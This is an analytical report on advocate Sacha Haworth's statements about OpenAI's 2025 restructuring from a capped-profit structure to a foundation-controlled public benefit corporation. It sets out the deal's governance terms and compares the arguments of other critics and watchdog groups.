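# Sacha Haworth on OpenAI's restructuring and nonprofit control

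## Sacha Haworth, her organisation and the change in OpenAI's structure

Sacha Haworth is the executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, a Washington advocacy group that campaigns for regulation of large technology companies. In June 2025 her group and the Midas Project, another watchdog nonprofit, published *The OpenAI Files*, a report critical of OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Since 2019 a for-profit company under the charity's control has done most of OpenAI's work. The restructuring raised questions about how much of that control would survive and who would collect the profits if the company became very valuable. OpenAI completed the change on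 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on conditions, not to oppose it.

Haworth came to technology policy from Democratic politics. Her biography on the Tech Oversight Project staff page lists jobs at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, at House Majority PAC and on Capitol Hill. In the 2020 presidential race she ran American Bridge 21st Century's paid advertising, which tried to win over former Trump voters in rural areas. According to Mozilla's *Tech Oversight Project* directory entry, her work on AI centres on competition and consumer protection. She has warned members of Congress and the National Economic Council about dominant firms' tactics for cutting off rivals in AI. The Tech Oversight Project has a wider agenda, and its *About Us* page calls for new laws on antitrust, online safety, privacy and artificial intelligence. The page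 also names Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as companies with too much power.

The group launched in January 2022. Its main funders then were the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit led by the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, according to a story from The Hill republished on the Tech Oversight Project's site. (PYMNTS's *Tech Oversight Project Push for New Antitrust Legislation* specifies that the Economic Security Project's money came from its advocacy arm.) In April 2025 both funders were among more than fifty organisations that petitioned California's attorney general to halt the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists the Omidyar Network and an "Economy Security Project" among the signatories. The second name is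 evidently a misprint, since the Economic Security Project published the same announcement as *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). The funding reports predate the petition by three years, though, and are not evidence that either funder paid for the group's work on OpenAI.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no owners. Donors give it money, and the state usually exempts it from tax, on the understanding that it will pursue a stated purpose. The law therefore ties its assets to that purpose, and its directors may not transfer them to private investors for less than they are worth. OpenAI received about $137 million in cash donations in its early years, according to OpenAI (2024). The rule covers that money and everything the charity later built or acquired, including its rights in the for-profit company.

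California applied this rule in the 1990s, when nonprofit health care providers converted into companies. The California Wellness Foundation's chief executive recalled in the San Francisco Foundation release that the foundation exists because HealthNet's charitable assets had to keep serving the public.

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to enforce the rule themselves. In Delaware, where the OpenAI nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out that office's authority under a state statute on the supervision of charities. The attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable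 assets, and that responsibility extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Either official could have sued to stop the restructuring, which gave both a strong bargaining position. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024 and later hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. The Markup (2025) reported that Rob Bonta of California wrote to OpenAI about the plan and the value of its assets, with an answer due by 8 January 2025.

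### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI created its for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. The arm, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, let investors and employees earn a return up to a limit, and any excess belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's directors governed the business. The nonprofit wholly owned a second company that controlled the for-profit, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The for-profit's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Investors agreed in writing that this duty came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial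 stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the money they put in. If one of them invested $1 million and the stake grew to $500 million, the investor would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $400 million. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep the full $500 million, and the nonprofit would gain only through shares it owned itself.

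If the company does very well but the same stake grows to only $50 million, the stake stays below the cap. The investor then keeps everything under either arrangement, and the nonprofit's claim on the excess is worth nothing. A capped-profit structure pays the nonprofit only in extreme outcomes, while shares also pay it in moderate ones but give it a smaller part of the extreme gains unless its holding is very large.

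OpenAI negotiated lower caps individually with later investors. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Under a fivefold cap, the investor in the example would keep $5 million and the nonprofit would receive $495 million. OpenAI has never published the full schedule of caps, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what the nonprofit's claim was worth when the nonprofit gave it up.

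### Two plans: December 2024 and May 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of others the business affects. OpenAI argued that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the amount of money it now needed. The PBC would take OpenAI's mission as its public purpose and "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hire staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

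The announcement did not specify who would choose the PBC's directors. In an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect them, and the nonprofit would have been one shareholder among several, with a minority of the stock. Independent financial advisers were to set the size of its stake. Press reports in January 2025 put the stake at about $30 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, converts that figure to between 9% and 19% of the company. The range is wide because OpenAI was then raising money at about twice its previous valuation.

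OpenAI dropped the central part of this plan on 5 May 2025, leaving the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The for-profit would still become a PBC whose directors had to weigh shareholders' interests along with the mission, but the nonprofit's board would continue to select those directors, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI nonprofit keeps control as Sam Altman backs off restructuring plan* reported.

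The revised plan removed the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Everyone, including the nonprofit, would now hold ordinary stock. OpenAI gave no figure for the nonprofit's share until September, when its chair said it was worth more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025).

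The May announcement also gave few details about how the nonprofit would keep control. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, asked whether the nonprofit would have shares with extra voting power or whether new investors could dilute its control, questions that were answered in October.

### The October 2025 deal

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and appear in neither attorney general's published document. California based its decision not to object on OpenAI's representation that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of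 view" to the nonprofit.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The higher the price is above that mark, the more shares it gets, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The Information reported that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion, a figure that Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* attributes to a single unnamed person involved in the talks.

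Under the old terms, if every stake in the company had carried a 100-fold cap and grown 500-fold, the nonprofit would have been due 80% of the total. Under the new terms it has 26%, before any dilution, plus whatever the warrant adds. If the stakes had grown only 50-fold, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms but would still have its 26% under the new ones.

The Foundation controls the PBC's board through its Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. Investors who buy ordinary shares cannot dilute that right. The PBC also needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for one existing class of stock). The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds its Class N shares, and under the California Attorney General's memorandum, its own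 board decides whether to give up the shares.

Both attorneys general call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining stock would have to favour it.

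The directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) may balance profit against the mission on most business, as directors of any PBC do, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The PBC's certificate of incorporation must contain that rule. In 2019, the mission took priority in everything the company did.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can order protective measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, was chair when the deal closed. He may attend every PBC board and committee meeting as an observer and receives the same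 information as the directors. The committee's detailed powers come from an unpublished board resolution of 15 September 2024, and the Foundation must tell California's attorney general before materially changing them.

**Directors who serve only the nonprofit.** When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, including Altman. The same people therefore had to supervise the company on behalf of the charity and run it with shareholders in mind. Both attorneys general required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, by 28 October 2026. California also required annual training to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

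The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum includes no veto, so the attorney general would have to base any objection on general charity law or a breach of the memorandum. Delaware's Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant changes in governance.

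California also obtained regular meetings with the Foundation's directors and the PBC's senior staff, and a public report at least once a year on the PBC's progress toward its mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the first report had not yet appeared that September. Bonta's promise not to object depends on whether what OpenAI told his office was accurate, and any dispute over the memorandum goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

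## What Haworth and the Tech Oversight Project said

Haworth's only known statement directly about the restructuring is three sentences long and appears in The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the press release that launched the report on 18 June. She accused OpenAI of using its mission to "virtue signal". She said the research showed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had lied to the company's directors more than once, was guilty of "self-dealing" and had "refused to invest in product safety". She also said the company was "putting lives at risk" and urged lawmakers and regulators to be as wary of OpenAI as they had become of other large technology companies.

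Haworth's quotation in the release is about Altman's conduct and how government should respond to it. She did not mention the profit caps, the nonprofit's board or the change to a public benefit corporation. The release's unsigned text argues against the restructuring, as does a quotation below hers from Tyler Johnston, the executive director of the Midas Project. The two arguments are connected, since a board's legal power over a company matters most when its chief executive is unreliable, but Haworth did not make that connection.

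### The report's case against the restructuring

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. Johnston spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The two groups counted more than 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, press reports and the accounts of dozens of former employees. They grouped their concerns into four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

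The groups' main objection to the restructuring was that removing the profit caps would let investors keep the proceeds if OpenAI built AI able to do all human labour. They also argued that investors had forced the change by making their money conditional on it, which was the kind of influence the 2019 structure existed to prevent. OpenAI itself had said that investors wanted conventional shares, which supports the factual part of this argument.

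The groups were more careful about nonprofit control. In *The OpenAI Files* they conceded that the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense", but complained that its board might lack the authority to hold the company to its mission. They compared OpenAI's 2019 pledge to put the mission ahead of investors' returns with its December 2024 plan for a public benefit corporation that would balance the two. The comparison still applied to the May 2025 plan, which kept that corporation.

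The Tech Oversight Project was blunter in its press release, warning that the restructuring could move "managerial control" from a board with a duty only to the public to a company with duties to shareholders. This was accurate but incomplete. A public benefit corporation does have its own board, which manages the business, but under the May plan the nonprofit would still choose that board. The group left this out, along with the fact that OpenAI had changed its proposal six weeks before the release.

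The groups wanted OpenAI to keep the caps, put its mission ahead of other interests, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past promises. In *The OpenAI Files*, a summary of the report, the journalist Filonov writes that the groups also called for a new investigation of Altman and for the nonprofit to stay in control. They addressed most of this to OpenAI, writing that the company still had "a narrow window to reclaim its mission". Haworth instead addressed lawmakers and regulators, but she did not name a law she wanted passed or a step she wanted the two attorneys general to take.

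### Lying to the board

The accusation that Altman lied concerns the period before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him and then took him back within days. The report gives two examples, which Filonov summarises. Altman told directors that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process when they had not. He also falsely said that one director wanted another removed.

Other accounts describe similar conduct. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in May 2024 that after she published a paper, he had lied to her colleagues to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a board discussion in the winter of 2022. Altman said that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned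 that the committee had approved only one.

The evidence here is specific, and Haworth's wording matches the report's. But Toner is central to two of these accounts, so they corroborate each other less than accounts from unconnected people would. Calling a false statement a lie also means claiming that the speaker knew it was false, and a chief executive can be wrong about which approvals his company has obtained. Altman denies the general charge. In May 2026 he testified that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Fortune.

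Two directors who joined after the firing rejected Toner's version of events. They had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Fortune (2024) reported that the summary OpenAI published attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" and ruled out several other causes, including product safety, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The summary is evidence against the idea that the directors fired Altman over dangerous products. But because the list of excluded causes omits statements to the board, the summary does not clear him of misleading the directors.

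### Self-dealing

Self-dealing means using a position of trust to arrange transactions that benefit oneself. The report's evidence is mostly about Altman's investments. The two groups pieced together his portfolio and found many companies that were OpenAI's partners or suppliers, or were in talks about a possible acquisition. The Verge names six: Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. The groups also objected that OpenAI treated directors as independent if they held no OpenAI equity, even when they had invested in companies that profited from working with it. OpenAI had not announced that any director would sit out the vote on the restructuring.

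Toner said Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund, according to Fortune (2024). Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024.

All of this establishes conflicts of interest, and the non-disclosure Toner described would be a serious failing in itself. Proving self-dealing would also require evidence that Altman took part in a decision that enriched him, or that OpenAI accepted worse terms because of his stake. The Tech Oversight Project made a weaker and better supported charge in the same press release as Haworth's accusation, where it referred to directors' "potential conflicts of interest".

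Stronger evidence came out after she spoke. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by other OpenAI critics, cites documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to its summary, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the October 2025 deal, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. In May 2026 Comer (2026), the chairman of the House oversight committee, asked Altman for documents and a briefing on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. These sums make the concern much more serious than it looked in June 2025. Whether the contracts amount to self-dealing still depends on who approved each one and on what terms.

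### Product safety and the risk to lives

Haworth's claim that Altman "refused to invest in product safety" goes furthest beyond the report. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*, the groups found that OpenAI had rushed safety evaluations to meet launch dates, sharply cut the time and resources for testing, and not given one safety team the resources it had promised. The report quotes Jan Leike, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, who said on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These findings describe a company that invested in some safety testing but spent too little on safety and let product deadlines override it.

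The best support for her point is a figure that came out ten months later. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control as they became more capable. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* recounted that researchers had told The New Yorker the team got less than 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If they are right, OpenAI delivered less than a tenth of what it promised. But the team studied the risks of future systems, so the figure does not show how much OpenAI spent on making ChatGPT safe for current users.

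The report gave little support for the statement that OpenAI was "putting lives at risk". Its main findings on safety concern hurried tests, secrecy and the treatment of staff who objected. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars. Altman said he had not known of the threat, although his signature was on documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Such agreements bear on safety indirectly, because they can hide dangers from regulators and the public, but they do not identify anyone injured by a product. Haworth did not say whether she meant that ChatGPT was already harming people or that later systems might.

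Johnston called the report "an archival project" in an interview with The Verge and said the groups were leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. Haworth, by contrast, presented her conclusions as what the research "shows". Her conclusion about lying matched the report's, but her accusations about self-dealing and safety spending were firmer than the report's evidence of conflicts and neglect.

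### How the press and OpenAI responded

OpenAI did not publicly answer the report when it came out. It declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Nolan noted that much of the material had already appeared in the press, and that the report's new contribution was collecting it in one place with proposals for reform. The Decoder wrote in *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) that the site compiled "internal documents", which makes the site sound more like a leak than it was.

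The groups expected questions about who was behind the report, since OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and competing with several of the richest companies. They stated in *The OpenAI Files* that they had received no funding, assistance or editorial direction from Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. Filonov opened his summary with the question of motive and quoted this statement in reply. He was less impressed by the demands, which he found fairly obvious, and he doubted that anyone would force OpenAI to meet them, although the two attorneys general then reviewing the restructuring had the power to try.

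### Later statements: public money, products and elections

No statement by Haworth was found on the May 2025 reversal, the October 2025 deal, OpenAI's planned share listing or the May 2026 verdict, in which a jury rejected Musk's case against the company (Fortune, 2026). A list of the Tech Oversight Project's press releases from 10 September to 17 November 2025 has no entry on the deal. In those weeks the group campaigned on data centres, chatbots that endanger children, and technology companies' donations toward a White House ballroom.

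Haworth criticised OpenAI again on 6 November, nine days after the deal closed, in The Tech Oversight Project's *If Big Tech Wants Taxpayers to Subsidize Them* (2025). She was responding to a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. The group wrote that Friar had "called for a federal bailout of OpenAI". Friar had in fact told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could make it cheaper to finance AI chips and data centres. She later wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

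Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot. Taxpayers would have carried some of OpenAI's risk, so the group had reason to object. But Friar had not asked for a bailout, which is the rescue of a company that is already failing, and the release did not mention her clarification. Haworth went further than her group and said that technology companies planned to drive themselves "to the point of insolvency" and then have the government save them. She also complained that OpenAI and its peers had promised cures for cancer and delivered nothing close. She argued that companies that wanted public money should make products that benefit Americans and not only "their billionaire CEOs". Like the dispute over the profit caps, this argument is about who gains from AI, but she did not mention the caps or the nonprofit.

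In January 2026 she attacked the launch of ChatGPT Health, a service that connects to users' health and fitness data. She said that ChatGPT had driven minors to suicidal thoughts, coached them in how to kill themselves and discouraged them from seeking help. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted in the same release that OpenAI faced a growing number of lawsuits making such allegations, but she stated them as fact. She also said that companies like Apple should be considered "complicit" for partnering with OpenAI. The only tie to Apple described in the release is that the service links to Apple Health and to fitness apps that Apple supports. The group cited findings from *The OpenAI Files* on safety promises and restrictive contracts, but left out those on the restructuring.

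Haworth then criticised Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million of the $75 million it had raised, according to the Tech Oversight Project. OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, had said of the committee, "That's not OpenAI." Haworth disagreed, calling the company and the committee "two sides of the same coin". She said the committee was doing OpenAI's bidding because Lehane had conceived it and Brockman had funded and launched it.

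The donations make OpenAI's president one of the committee's most important backers, but they do not show that OpenAI directed the spending. Other donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also paid for the campaign. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million, but after an intense backlash he no longer intended to give the full amount, according to a New York Times report described by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

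Haworth's group returned to the nonprofit theme once, in an unsigned newsletter in April 2026. It was responding to a New Yorker investigation of Altman that, according to Tech Brew, drew on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The group accused Altman of having "betrayed OpenAI's original nonprofit mission" and called him a "serial liar" whose leadership was dangerous as the company approached its share listing. It also attacked the WilmerHale investigation because the firm had not interviewed key company leaders and had delivered its findings orally. Arguing that Altman had turned out to be "just like every other Big Tech CEO", the group asked Congress to pass AI safety and privacy laws. It did not ask for the profit caps to be restored or for a stronger nonprofit board.

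## How other critics argued against the restructuring

Other critics made legal arguments against the restructuring, though Haworth did not. They shared the premise that OpenAI's nonprofit held its claim on the company's profits and its power over the company's decisions for the public. The restructuring would give investors more of both. The critics disagreed about which mattered more. Former employees and legal scholars prioritized the nonprofit's power, while a coalition of California charities wanted people independent of OpenAI to control the nonprofit's wealth.

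### The Midas Project and a duty to everyone

In the June 2025 press release from The Tech Oversight Project, Tyler Johnston said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". He was describing a fiduciary duty, which requires someone who manages property for other people to put those people's interests first. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary, so in his view the restructuring could deprive each person of "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled".

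Under charity law, the directors owed a duty to the public, but ordinary people could not have sued over it or collected a share of OpenAI's profits. The public stood to lose a legally protected purpose and, if OpenAI did extremely well, a very large sum of money to pursue it.

The archival work that Johnston described to The Verge was partly meant to show how OpenAI's conduct in 2025 departed from its vision in the late 2010s. Such a record matters more for a charity than for an ordinary company, because a charity's purpose binds later directors, while a company can change its strategy whenever its owners agree. OpenAI's early documents therefore help to establish what it still owed, although they do not show which early promises were legally binding and which were only plans.

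The May 2025 plan did not satisfy the Midas Project, which the following month, in *The OpenAI Files*, asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps. After the October deal, it objected that the caps had already entitled the nonprofit to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows". Zvi quotes this statement in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

That objection depends on how much weight to give unlikely but enormous success. Suppose every investor has a 100-fold cap, and the company has a 95% chance of growing 50-fold and a 5% chance of growing 5,000-fold. For each dollar invested, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps in the likely case and $4,900 in the unlikely one, an average of $245. With a 26% share and no caps, it would receive $13 or $1,300, an average of about $77. The nonprofit does better with the shares nineteen times out of twenty,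 but the claim it gave up is worth about three times as much on average. The warrant would narrow the gap. Zvi called one projection that valued the company at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly", but he agreed that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

### Former employees and the price of control

The most detailed legal case for nonprofit control came in April 2025 from Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, heads a list of signatories that includes nine other former employees, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several law professors. Haworth's group, the Tech Oversight Project, signed as an organisation two months before she spoke, though her own name is not on the letter.

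The signatories argued that OpenAI exists to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. Greg Brockman had said much the same in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." By this reasoning, a better chance of building AGI first does not justify a change that makes AGI less likely to benefit the public.

The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Charity law ties the nonprofit's assets to its purpose, which is to influence how AGI turns out, and it already controlled one of the leading companies trying to build AGI. Money could not buy that much influence again. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have worked on health care, education and science, which are good causes but not the one OpenAI was founded for. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling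 control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's new shares would only replace its existing claim on profits, so it might receive nothing for giving up control.

However, control of a company is worth less if the company falls behind, and OpenAI had told a court that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. The signatories replied that a competitive edge serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals. They argued that the best reason to think so was OpenAI's duty to the public, which the plan would remove. If the worry was China, they said, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American developer. These answers are logically sound, but the signatories did not estimate how far OpenAI would fall behind if investors stayed away.

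They had a stronger argument when they asked why nonprofit control had to end just because investors disliked the profit caps. OpenAI's May plan removed the caps but kept a form of nonprofit control, which suggests that ending it was unnecessary.

In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply to the letter, which said that the nonprofit would be strengthened and would grow with the business. A spokesperson added that other AI companies were also public benefit corporations, including Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

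Hedley was unimpressed by OpenAI's reversal in the May plan. "This does not seem at all like a victory," he told a Politico podcast, according to Bye's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, told Bye that appointing a company's directors "is not really non-profit control in the meaningful sense". Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law program at UCLA, wanted the nonprofit to have contractual vetoes as well as a majority of the votes.

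A follow-up letter of 12 May from Not for Private Gain (2025) was warmer and said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction". But it also explained why the power to choose directors might not be enough. A PBC director must balance profit against the mission no matter who appointed them, so if the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement might make the same choice.

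The mission would also be hard to enforce. Attorneys general oversee charities, but they have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit ahead of the company's stated purpose. Only significant shareholders can sue over that, and the signatories found no reported case of any doing so since Delaware created the PBC more than a decade earlier. They asked that the company's certificate of incorporation require it to put the mission first in everything. They also wanted either much stronger powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire executives, or some other independent means of enforcement.

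The October deal gave Not For Private Gain part of what it had asked for. In its November statement, the group judged the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. The mission now came first on safety and security, though the group regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other conflicts with commercial interests, such as those over lobbying. The attorneys general had also made the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, but the group did not think the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival was legally binding, because it was missing from the certificate of incorporation.

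The nonprofit had also lost the right to govern AGI itself, which the group called "a poignant loss". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI. They now last until 2032, and Microsoft may develop commercial uses for AGI too, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the statement's four signers.

The group was also uneasy about the warrant, whose tenfold price target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed even though the nonprofit's safety committee must decide when to hold a model back. The near-identical boards were a more basic weakness. The group wrote that the nonprofit's power to choose the directors would be "effectively meaningless" if their first loyalty was to the company.

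Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the deal was clearly better than the December plan but "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". He found it harder to say whether it improved on the structure it replaced, partly because the attorneys general now have authority over less of the business but meet its leaders regularly and can enforce specific written terms. Whitmer thought public pressure had helped them hold out against a wealthy opponent, and he wanted the safety committee, then four part-time volunteers, to hire its own staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported early signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight the agreements called for.

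### Charities that wanted the money moved

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California foundations, unions and nonprofits, focused more on the charity's assets than on who ran OpenAI. In an April 2025 petition announced by the San Francisco Foundation, the coalition asked California's attorney general to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of those assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, accepted that nonprofit status "may no longer suit OpenAI" and thought the company could give it up if the public was paid in full.

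The petitioners put the assets at "up to $300 billion", roughly the valuation of the whole company at the time. That figure is an upper limit, because investors had a claim on part of the value, up to the caps on their returns.

The coalition's main precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that transferred assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. It later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Under the October deal, OpenAI's nonprofit received stock worth about forty times as much. But the coalition had asked for independent recipients, and almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

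The precedent also fits OpenAI's purpose less well than an insurer's. A foundation can use health-insurance money to pay for health care directly, but it cannot use OpenAI's money to buy back the power to halt one of OpenAI's models. A solution that satisfied EyesOnOpenAI could therefore still have failed the test in the former employees' letter.

The coalition rejected the deal on the day OpenAI announced it. Orson Aguilar, a coalition leader, told CalMatters that the nonprofit still operated "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and feared that other start-ups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead who had signed the April letter, was milder in his criticism. He thought the safety committee needed more independence to work well.

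In September 2025, when OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) asked both attorneys general to reject the plan. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Public Citizen's response to the final deal, co-president Robert Weissman said he saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had controlled the company since the failed attempt to oust Altman in November 2023. He expected the Foundation to act like a corporate foundation, doing some good while serving the company's interests. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the Foundation and give its resources, including the value of its controlling interest, to new charities.

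Weissman also feared that the deal would protect OpenAI's managers from shareholders, because a compliant nonprofit would always vote with management. The former employees, by contrast, worried that shareholders could remove directors who took the mission too seriously. Both dangers are real. Shareholders' power to remove directors is the greater one if the Foundation's directors act independently of the company, but otherwise the Foundation's control mainly protects Altman and his colleagues.

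Weissman's remedy of dissolving the Foundation would stop it from shielding management. But the attorneys general exercise their authority over OpenAI's safety decisions through the Foundation and its safety committee. Without a successor that held the same powers, they would have much less to enforce.

### Where Haworth differed

These disputes were mostly about remedies. The critics all thought OpenAI owed the public more than it was offering and that its directors had too many conflicts of interest. The groups also worked together, and Not For Private Gain thanked EyesOnOpenAI for helping to improve the deal. In her statement, Haworth shared their suspicion of OpenAI's leaders, but her fears and requests were different.

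| | Harm feared | Remedy sought | Addressed to | Weight given to Altman's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haworth | Unsafe products that endanger lives | The wariness shown to other large technology companies | Lawmakers and regulators | Central |
| Midas Project | The public loses its share of AI's gains | Profit caps and a mission that comes first | Mainly OpenAI and the public | Substantial, as one of four subjects in its joint report |
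| Former employees and scholars | Investors' interests shape AGI | Nonprofit control and an enforceable duty to the mission | Both attorneys general | Small |
| EyesOnOpenAI | Charitable wealth goes to investors | Transfer of the assets to independent nonprofits | California's attorney general | Small |
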